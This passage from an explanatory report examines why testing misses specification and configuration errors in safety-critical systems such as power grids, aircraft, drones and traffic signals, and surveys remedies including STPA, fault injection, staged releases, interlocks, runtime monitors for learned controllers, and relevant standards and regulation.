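Engineers had checked many of the faulty systems in these cases before any harm occurred. A contractor had tested the traffic signal at Fox River Grove, Airbus had run its new filter in a simulator, and AEMO had simulated faults near the wind farms. Most of these checks went as planned but could not have revealed the mistake.

### How common requirement errors are

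Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. There were 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, each with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. These totals cover all such errors, so they do not show what share came from requirements. The results are also partly good news, because testing caught the errors before the software went into use.

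Testing did not catch everything on later missions. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined requirement changes that engineers made on seven spacecraft because of problems after launch. They write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on many complicated systems continue to discover requirements "into deployment and beyond".

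The best-known count from industry is in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share for each primary cause, from which the number of incidents follows:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
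|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

With only 34 incidents, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%, even if the sample were random. It probably was not, since HSE wanted case studies of obvious, preventable defects. The figures are also old. HSE first published the analysis in 1995 and left it unchanged in 2003, though it considers the lessons still valid. *Design and implementation of safety systems* (Hodgins, 2024) still uses the 1995 booklet as the starting point for judging progress.

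None of these counts includes wrong requirements that have not yet caused trouble. The counts support the claim that specification errors are a leading cause of control-system incidents, but they cannot be used to estimate how many such errors are in service today.

### How a check can miss a wrong value

Most tests compare a program with its requirements, so a program that correctly implements a wrong requirement passes. At Fox River Grove, the contractor repeatedly found the signal "operating as programmed". O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control* describes a simpler example, an alarm meant to warn that a water supply for firefighting was unavailable. The alarm was set to sound when the water pressure fell. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. A tester who lowered the pressure would have heard the alarm and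 approved it. A reviewer can question the requirement itself, but to find the error they need to know something its writer overlooked.

A wrong value may also have no effect on the results that people examine. On days when California had enough electricity for both exports and local demand, a reviewer who checked the schedules would have found nothing wrong.

Configuration data often gets less scrutiny than code. Programmers may have to explain each changed line to a colleague, while other staff can change a number or a list as routine work. Union Pacific shortened its warning setting as a routine change, and the lists of protected sites in Texas depended on forms that gas companies might never send.

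Simulation can miss a setting that the model leaves out. AEMO's wind farm models had no dip counters, so running more simulations, or more severe ones, would not have exposed them. These causes can also combine, as with the dip counter, which was a configuration value, was missing from the models, and mattered only after several faults in quick succession.

### What a faultless record can prove

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

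(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If *p* were any higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The UK flight-plan processor had handled about 15 million plans before it shut down. That record put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 3 in 15 million, or one failure in 5 million plans. At 3 million plans a year, almost five years without a shutdown could not rule out an average rate of one every 20 months.

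Aviation sets much stricter limits. Airbus's target for the A330 was no more than one uncontrollable nose-down command in a billion hours. To support that bound, a system needs to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years for one copy or 34 years for 10,000 copies running together. Even if no A330 or A340 had ever dived, their 28 million flight hours would have supported a bound of only one dive in about 9 million hours.

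Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a limit ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a system that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see that failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

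Faster testing helps only for programs that run infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's formula. For a program that runs every five minutes, as grid dispatch does, it would take about 380 years. A real dispatch calculation would probably take longer than a tenth of a second, and someone would still have to check whether each answer was right.

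Butler and Finelli also considered fixing errors one by one and predicting the reliability of the corrected program. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated this trend and estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to meet the limit, and that finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

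Their argument does not apply to less demanding targets. Running ten copies of a system for about four months can support a bound of one failure in 10,000 hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

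### Why routine trials reveal little about emergencies

All these bounds assume representative trials. Let *c* be the share of operating hours in which a dangerous combination occurs, such as a heatwave and a failed generator. The chance of failure in a randomly chosen hour is

(1 − *c*) × *p*₁ + *c* × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the chance of failure in an ordinary hour and *p*₂ is the chance during the combination. A million ordinary hours without a failure limit *p*₁ to about 3 in a million. They put no limit on *p*₂, which could be 1.

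Suppose the combination occurs in one hour out of 10 million. Then a million randomly chosen hours have about a 10% chance of including it. The overall risk looks tiny even if the system always fails in that hour. But if a heatwave raises *c* to one in 20 for the next few days, the chance of failure in each hour rises to about 5%, even though the software hasn't changed.

The same calculation limits what a robotaxi company can prove by mileage. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 (an invented figure) passes an active freeway closure. A fleet that drives 100 million miles would then drive only 10,000 of them beside closures. Even with no failures on those miles, the company could not rule out a failure rate of one every 3,300 miles beside closures, however well the cars drove elsewhere.

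### How quickly combinations multiply

Testing unusual combinations directly soon becomes impossible. A controller with 20 on/off settings has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. If it depends on 50 components and at most two are broken at once, there are

1 + 50 + (50 × 49 ÷ 2) = 1,276

possible fault states. Testing every configuration in every fault state would take about 1.34 billion tests, or 42 years at one a second. Each further on/off setting doubles the number. The order and timing of faults multiply it again. On the Qantas aircraft, two spikes from one unit were dangerous only when the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began.

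Testers can run fewer tests by covering pairs of settings instead of every full combination. For the 20 on/off settings, eight well-chosen tests cover every combination of every pair. This works when two settings are enough to cause a failure. The UK shutdown required six attributes of a flight plan to coincide, so tests chosen only to cover pairs would probably have missed it.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

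If testing cannot find every mistake, several teams could write the same program, and the system could choose its output by majority vote. This is called N-version programming. If three versions fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3*p*². If each fails once in 1,000 inputs, the vote would fail about three times in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million random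 tests on every program and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the least reliable failed 9,656 times, or in about 1% of the tests. By the earlier formula, 200 successful tests support only an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, and the least reliable program had about a 14% chance of passing all 200.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed on a single input. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The programs that failed together often came from different universities. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

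Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. Separating the students could not prevent mistakes that came from the same gaps in their knowledge of mathematics.

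Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 17. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of 700 failures per million inputs for a single program and 40 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have had about 1.5 failures per million inputs (3 × 0.0007²), a reduction by a factor of nearly 500.

### The dispute and the 2026 repeat

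Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, an inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics thought that better development methods would have eliminated most of the faults, and described the work as casual programming by students. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

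Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics' study had tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA study of 20 programs did test this and confirmed their result, even though one of the critics took part. Their reply was a strong defence of the finding on independence, but it did not establish how much shared failures would fall with better methods, because nobody had compared methods in a controlled experiment.

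Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programs that write software. They used 23 AI models and three programming languages to make 69 versions, of which 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many versions had the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

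Voting in groups of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues concluded that the approach is useful. Much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs had the same mistake.

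Both experiments measured coding errors against a reference that the researchers believed to be correct, so they did not test specification errors. Voting can even preserve a specification error. If one programmer happened to build the safe behaviour, the versions that followed the faulty specification would outvote that programmer's version.

### Automated searches for dangerous settings

Drones are convenient for studying bad combinations of settings, because their control programs have hundreds of settings and researchers can crash simulated drones without damaging real ones. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched ArduPilot, a popular flight-control program, for combinations that made a drone unstable even though each value was within its recommended range.

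Their tool, LGDFuzzer, first trains a neural network on records of simulated flights to predict a drone's next position and movement. A search program then changes the settings repeatedly, keeping those for which the network predicts the largest deviations. This is much faster than simulating a flight for every combination. Finally, the tool simulates flights with the suspicious combinations to check the network's predictions.

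LGDFuzzer examined 46,500 configurations and flagged 2,319, of which 2,036 proved unstable. The researchers confirmed 106 of these on real drones, some of which crashed. They also found 564 cases in which ArduPilot rejected a configuration before take-off but accepted it in flight, because the designers had left out the safety check there, even though a bad setting in flight could do immediate harm.

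About 88% of the warnings were correct, but this figure does not show how many dangerous combinations the tool missed. All the training flights followed the same test mission, and the search covered only settings that affect the drone's tilt and rotation. The tool could therefore have missed a combination that was dangerous only on another route or through another part of the controller.

*RouthSearch* (2025) looks for safe ranges for the values that determine how strongly a drone corrects its course. It judges each flight against formal rules for how a drone should behave, so it would miss a mistake in those rules, just as an ordinary test misses a wrong requirement. The tool in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) varies the timing of commands and changes between flight modes. In one failure, a drone crossed a geofence, the boundary of its permitted area,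 and then returned to an earlier mode with an outdated target, which made it fly jerkily. However, in the three sets of tests the paper describes, the geofence was active only when there was no wind or sensor disturbance, so the tests could not show what happens when a drone crosses a geofence during such a disturbance.

In *RisConFix*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider it nearly impossible to find every risky configuration before flight. They used a language model to change the settings after a simulated drone began to misbehave. This repaired 97% of 1,421 known bad configurations with one model and 82% with another. But 39 of the configurations caused no trouble during the test mission with either model, which suggests that a bad configuration can pass a single test flight.

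### What learned components add

An engineer who knows that a pump should start at 1.2 metres can test it just below and just above that level. A learned component has no written threshold, so a tester can't look up where its behaviour changes. The ATSB suggested that Airbus could have tried every type of input in each mode of its filter, but a neural network that interprets camera images has no such list of modes, and nobody can list every possible image.

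Developers usually train and test a network on separate examples from the same collection. If that collection comes from ordinary driving, the test contains few rare cases. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a utility pole within the driveable part of an alley. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none, so a network that misjudged every such pole could still get a perfect score. Developers can add rare images, but only of dangers they have thought of. Airbus faced the same difficulty when it chose which false readings to simulate.

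The network in LGDFuzzer is an extreme example. Before training it, the researchers discarded all flights that became unstable, because they thought these were too complex and would interfere with the training. The network was therefore used to identify dangerous settings after being trained only on safe flights. This was acceptable in a search tool, since a simulator checked the network's warnings before anyone relied on them, but a similar gap in the training data for a vehicle's controller could directly affect the steering.

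Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it can change a network's outputs for inputs it previously handled correctly. The developer then has to restart the count of failure-free trials, because the old count applied to a different network.

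## Engineering practices that prevent or contain such errors

Engineers cannot rely on ordinary tests to find mistakes in the requirements, but they can search for dangerous commands before a system goes into service, control its settings more strictly, and add separate mechanisms that limit the damage from the errors that remain. Much of the published evidence for these practices comes from people who developed or use them.

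### Searching for unsafe commands with STPA

Many older hazard analyses start from a part that breaks, but System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes STPA can help engineers anticipate.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps. For the Texas power cuts of February 2021, they might run as follows:

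1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system. One hazard here, H-1, is that the grid has too little generation to meet demand.
2. They draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. ERCOT orders a utility to cut demand, the utility opens circuit breakers, and the grid's frequency shows ERCOT whether the cut was large enough. The utility relies on its customer records to know what each circuit supplies.
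3. They take each command and work through four ways in which it can be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur.

The third step gives these results for the command to disconnect a circuit:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The utility does not give it | The frequency is falling, but the circuit stays on |
| The utility gives it in the wrong situation | The circuit supplies a gas plant while power stations are short of gas |
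| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Generators have already shut down because of the low frequency |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The same homes go without heating for days because the cuts do not rotate |

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe command in five parts: the controller, the type of mistake, the command, the situation and the hazard. The gas plant entry becomes "The utility gives the command to disconnect a circuit while the circuit supplies a gas plant that power stations depend on (H-1)". Reversing it produces the requirement that the utility must not disconnect a circuit while it supplies such a plant. The entry must include the situation because disconnecting a circuit is sometimes necessary.

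In the fourth step, the analysts might find that the gas company never filed its form, so the utility's records do not show the plant. The records might be out of date because the utility has since moved the plant to another circuit. Or an automatic relay might disconnect the circuit even though the utility's staff had chosen to keep it on. Each cause needs a different remedy, such as comparing the records with a regulator's list of gas plants. The analysts keep the entry even if the plant has a backup generator, since the generator could fail or be too small.

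The result depends on the situations the analysts think of. An analyst who did not know that gas plants need electricity from the grid would probably write "hospital" in the table and leave out the gas plants. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT to list unsafe commands for a system that manages electricity demand. One answer was that the system might ignore the priority of different consumers when it sheds load. This danger is relevant, but the answer is too general to have revealed which sites were missing in Texas. The study found that more specific questions produced more precise answers. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (2023) uses a version of STPA with an extra step, in which analysts match each controller to its actual devices and networks and look for ways to attack them.

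Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson developed the method, and their handbook describes none of these comparisons in detail. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. They do not report how many would have caused an outage, and their systems run data centres, not physical equipment.

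### Checking the order of priorities automatically

In a priority-order check, engineers list every required ranking, such as "local demand before low-priority exports", in a file separate from the penalty prices. Whenever someone changes a price, a program compares every pair and blocks the change if two prices are tied or in the wrong order. Ten ranked constraints make only 45 pairs, so the check is almost instant.

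In California, this check would have flagged the tied prices in the supply check. It would have caught the $1,500 export price only if CAISO's engineers had written the required ranking correctly in the file, and they might have repeated the mistake there.

Even correctly ordered prices can produce the wrong result on a real network. In the earlier example of a town with one line, overloading the line cost $4,000 for each megawatt-hour and leaving demand unserved cost $1,500. Cutting one megawatt of demand took one megawatt off the line. On a network with several routes, the same cut might take only 0.3 megawatts off the overloaded line, because the rest of the relief goes to other lines. If *s* is this share, the optimiser must cut 1 ÷ *s* megawatts of demand to remove one megawatt of overload. Leaving fuel costs aside, it protects the line only if

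*p*(overload) > *p*(unserved demand) ÷ *s*.

With *s* = 0.3, the right side is $5,000. The optimiser therefore overloads the line, although the prices are in the right order.

Engineers can find such cases by testing the system in conditions where it cannot meet all its aims. They run the optimiser with a generator or line missing and see which constraint it breaks. The same approach works for a learned controller, which has no table of penalty prices. A tester could keep everything else constant and add cars to the main road until the controller stops giving priority to an ambulance. The designers can then decide whether that threshold is acceptable.

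### Treating configuration data like code

Engineers can keep thresholds, lists and penalty prices in a version control system, as programmers normally do with code. The system records who changed what and why. A second person reviews each change, automatic tests run before it takes effect, and a program regularly compares the equipment's settings with the approved ones.

These steps mainly prevent configuration errors, but they can expose a specification error if the tests include a rule for the whole system. At Fox River Grove, a test could have compared the railway's guaranteed warning time with the time a bus needed to get clear. The test would have failed in 1994, when the new controllers made the long delay routine. To run it, the railway and the highway department would have had to share their numbers.

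Programs also change settings, and those changes need the same controls. Google has a program that lowers a service's computing quota if the service consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a falsely low usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed, according to the USENIX article. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but it did not notify anyone. When the smaller quota took effect, it caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas but knew less about how usage figures reached it. A program that updates power-line limits could fail in the same way.

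### Injecting faults, including two at once

Fault injection, which researchers use to flip bits in neural networks, also works on whole systems. Engineers disconnect a component or falsify a reading, usually in a simulator, and check whether the system stays safe. These tests can expose an error that takes effect only after a hardware fault, such as the reversed penalty prices in the town example.

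Systems with backups need tests with at least two faults at the same time, because an error in the backup, like the one in Hong Kong's third train-control computer, may stay hidden until the main equipment fails. Engineers cannot test every pair of faults in a large system, but they can start with pairs likely to occur together, such as faults in a device and its standby, in two power lines on the same towers, or in a line and the sensor that measures it.

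A simulated test provides evidence only if the simulator reaches an answer. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes tests of a learned grid controller in which one generator or one line was removed at a time. All 20 generator tests worked, but in 19 of the 20 line tests the power-flow calculation did not reach a solution. Shamseldein attributes this to the grid model and the calculation method, not the controller. Those 19 tests therefore provide no evidence of how the controller would handle a broken line.

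### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a small part of its fleet or network and expands the release only if chosen measurements stay normal. It keeps the old version ready and decides beforehand what would trigger a rollback, or return to that version. This limits the damage from any kind of new error that appears during the early stages.

Suppose that a new version of robotaxi software wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000. The company installs it on 150 cars, each of which meets two such buses a day. (These figures are invented.) In a week the cars meet 2,100 buses, and the chance of at least one violation is

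1 − 0.999^2,100 ≈ 88%.

After one day it would be only 26%, and during the school holidays it would be close to zero. Likewise, an error that takes effect only in a heatwave could pass through every stage in spring.

Some components cannot be divided because everyone shares them. In 2016 a bug in YouTube's memory caching system caused a 15-minute global outage, according to Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. A grid operator has only one dispatch program in control, but the operator can run a new version alongside it without letting the new version send commands. Staff can then compare the two versions' decisions, but they cannot see how the grid would have responded to the new version's decisions.

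A rollback requires an older version that is safe and still works with the equipment. In November 2025, some older A320s could not use the quick rollback to earlier software.

### Independent interlocks

An interlock is a separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous command or state. A simple example is the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and so detects what drivers see, whatever the controller has commanded. Engineers configure it with the movements that may have a green light together. If the monitor detects any other combination for more than a fraction of a second, it takes control of the signals from the controller and makes them flash, commonly red in all directions, in which case drivers take turns as they would at a stop sign.

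The monitor can limit the harm from a programming mistake, a wrong setting or a short circuit without identifying which one occurred. It is also easy to check, because four traffic movements form only six pairs, which gives a technician six yes-or-no entries to verify. But if the technician marks two crossing movements as compatible, the monitor will allow both to have a green light at once. The monitor also protects only against the danger its designers chose, conflicting green lights, and there were none at Fox River Grove.

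An interlock can cause harm by blocking a command that people need. The Airbus A320's software prevented reverse thrust and other braking until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, using signs such as wheel speed and a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landing at Warsaw in a crosswind touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds and reverse thrust did not work for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

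Leveson and Thomas describe a similar accident in Moscow in 2012. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the switches on a Tupolev's wheels did not register its weight, so the reverse thrust stayed off. The pilots increased engine power because they expected reverse thrust, and this pushed the aircraft forward into an embankment.

### Checking sensor readings

A controller can reject readings that are outside the possible range, change too quickly or are too old. It can also check whether readings are consistent with physical laws. For example, the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out, apart from small losses. If one sensor shows 300 megawatts going in and two others show 180 and 70 coming out, at least one of the three is wrong, but this comparison alone doesn't show which.

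These checks mainly address hardware faults. The German controller's frozen readings in January 2019 were plausible, so a range check would have accepted them. An age check would have worked only if the equipment had sent a regular signal even when the flow was steady. A comparison with separate instruments eventually exposed the error.

Engineers must also choose how large a mismatch to tolerate. Suppose the three substation sensors have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. The standard deviation of the combined error is √3 × 5, or about 8.7 megawatts. If the alarm threshold is three times that, or 26 megawatts, about 0.27% of checks will raise a false alarm. With one check every four seconds, there will be about 58 false alarms a day. If the alarm sounds only after three mismatches in a row, and the errors are also independent from one check to the next, there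 will be about one false alarm in six years.

The longer wait delays a real alarm by eight seconds, and it would miss a false reading that lasts less than a second. The controller also needs a rule for what to do while a reading is in doubt. On the Qantas A330, the specification error was that rule, which held the last good value and then returned to live readings.

### Runtime monitors around learned controllers

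A runtime monitor lets a learned controller propose actions but checks each one before it takes effect. If *s* is the current state of the grid, *a* is the proposed action and *b* is a fallback action, the rule is:

carry out *a* if the predicted result of *a* in state *s* is within every limit; otherwise carry out *b*.

The monitor works regardless of how the controller chose *a*, which is useful when the controller is a neural network that nobody can inspect line by line. But the rule guarantees safety only if the prediction is accurate, the limits are right and *b* is safe.

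*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested such a monitor on a small simulated grid. The monitor simulated one step ahead, rejected actions that would overload a line, and normally took no action instead. The table gives averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps each, with forced line outages.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading, % of limit | Rejected actions per run |
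|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without monitor | 50 | 121 | – |
| Learned, with monitor | 158 | 114 | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller, with monitor | 200 | 85 | 0.25 |

With the monitor, the ordinary learned controller lasted three times as long, but lines still reached 114% of their limit on average. This is probably because a broken line can overload its neighbours before the controller acts, and doing nothing does not relieve them. The two-level controller chose from a restricted set of actions and rarely needed the monitor.

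There are reasons to be cautious about these results. On a much larger grid, the learned controller survived all 200 steps even without a monitor. The paper has one author, gives two different thresholds for rejecting an action (100% and 98% of a line's limit), and still contains a note about replacing its figures with the right images.

Shamseldein's monitor is more elaborate. It ran on a simplified model of the grid in northeastern North America with 48 generators and 233 lines, and it checked each proposal in two stages. The first stage estimates the new flow on every line as

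new flow ≈ measured flow + *h* × change in generation,

where *h* is the share of the change that passes through the line. Suppose a line carries 950 megawatts, its limit is 1,000, and the controller proposes 100 more from a generator with *h* = 0.6. The estimate is 1,010, so the monitor rejects the proposal. With *h* = 0.4 it is 990, which is within the limit. Shamseldein measured the error in this approximation and recommended a safety margin of about 10 megawatts, which would make even 990 a borderline case.

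The second stage predicts the grid's frequency over the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz, the level at which automatic load shedding starts in this model, or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second. If either stage rejects the proposal, a conventional controller takes over for that step.

In the first version, the learned controller chose each generator's total output, and some proposals jumped by gigawatts. The monitor rejected every one. Shamseldein then had the controller choose changes in output and penalised large changes during training, which brought rejections down to about 1%. However, the rate rose again under other conditions and when Shamseldein retrained the controller:

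| Test | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| First version | 100% |
| Final version, in the main test | 0.8% |
| Final version, on the original grid with more inertia | 99.9% |
| Final version, with inertia reduced by half | 11.5% |
| Retrained on the full data | 14% |
| Another retrained version, at various control speeds | 95–100% |

Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. The learned controller was trained on a model with less inertia than the simulated test grid, so its proposals suited a different grid. The test grid stayed within its limits because the conventional controller provided nearly all the control whenever the rejection rate was high. An operator who watched only the frequency could therefore conclude that the learned controller was working when it was contributing almost nothing, so the rejection rate needs its own alarm.

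The benefit of the learned controller is also uncertain. Shamseldein reports that it reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99%, but the conventional controller had already kept that error close to zero. The simulator forced supply and demand to balance at every step, which kept the frequency near 60 hertz with either controller.

### What a monitor can miss

A monitor's specification can also be incomplete. Shamseldein's frequency check treats the whole grid as one large generator. If the frequency is 0.1 hertz too high in one region and 0.1 hertz too low in another, the average looks normal even though the regions are swinging against each other. Shamseldein acknowledges that the monitor cannot detect such oscillations. Operators in Spain and Portugal had to deal with oscillations shortly before the April 2025 blackout.

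A monitor that checks only line loads and frequency would allow a controller to cut power to a hospital before a car park. To prevent that, engineers would have to add the customer ranking to the monitor. They could get the ranking wrong there too, though a rule in a monitor is easier to review than a priority spread through a neural network.

The monitor and the controller can also rely on the same false measurement. If a frozen sensor shows 700 megawatts on a line that is carrying 1,000, the monitor will approve actions that overload it. Using separate sensors for the monitor and the controller would reduce this danger. Shamseldein left tests with delayed or corrupted measurements for future work.

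*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that plan and act on their own in power grids, vehicles, computing and communications. It finds that runtime monitoring, formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) and human oversight were still weak in all four fields.

### Fallback modes and the people behind them

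Stopping a faulty controller helps only if something else can take over. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

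Manual control may be far slower, as it was when UK staff had to enter flight plans by hand in 2023. Planners can also underestimate how many staff they need if they assume that failures are independent. Suppose that 200 automated junctions each need a person's help 1% of the time. On average two need help at once, and six staff would be enough more than 99% of the time. But if a storm disables 50 junctions together, six staff will leave 44 without help. Waymo's remote team had this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

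A fallback that needs no staff can work during a staff shortage. Flashing red signals let traffic through slowly, and Shamseldein's conventional controller takes over automatically. Where people are essential, operators can reduce the workload before the backlog grows, as air traffic managers do when they limit flights.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training people to check AI outputs against other sensors, and limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. On the grid, a person cannot approve every action because protective relays must operate in a fraction of a second, but people can set the limits beforehand and decide when to switch off the learned controller.

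### Standards and voluntary guidance

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic and programmable systems that people depend on for safety. Regulators and contracts can require it, although it is not a law. Engineers must analyse the hazards, write requirements for each safety function and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours on average. The standard's software design rules also cover configuration data. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at the three higher levels.

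The European rail software standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, has separate requirements for the data that adapts a general signalling product to a particular line. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers dangers from malfunctions and includes rules for configuration data. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, including gaps in the specification, so it fits the errors in Waymo's recalls better. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, developers should define the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, and the vehicle should detect when it leaves them and switch to a safe fallback.

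Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes ways to use AI in safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles.

Manufacturers test conventional grid protection relays against IEC 60255, but protection based on machine learning still has no established basis for testing or certification, according to Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*. Only 16% of the studies in their earlier review used real-world data. They propose that every study specify seven things, including the available measurements, the time allowed for a decision and the validation method. In their simulated example, a neural network classified line faults almost perfectly, but its estimates of the fault locations were off by about 10% of the line's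 length on average. A conventional method with access to more measurements located the faults more accurately.

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary. Besides fallback modes, it recommends listing all AI components, logging their inputs and outputs, and testing them away from working equipment. It also advises buyers to require that suppliers disclose embedded AI and let operators disable it. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

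### Binding duties and the EU AI Act

Most binding duties in the cases above came from industry-specific rules. NERC can enforce its reliability standards against grid companies, Texas law now requires priority for critical gas facilities, and US railways must give at least 20 seconds' warning at a crossing. These duties apply whether or not the software uses AI.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and design for resilience to errors and faults.

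Which infrastructure systems count as safety components under the Act is open to dispute. The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI alarm for overloaded lines would fit that description, but a learned program that dispatches power stations might not, although the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Conventional software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act, so the Act would not have covered the German grid controller of 2019 or the fixed power-factor rule in Spain. The Act leaves most requirements for self-driving cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

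The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as road traffic and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.
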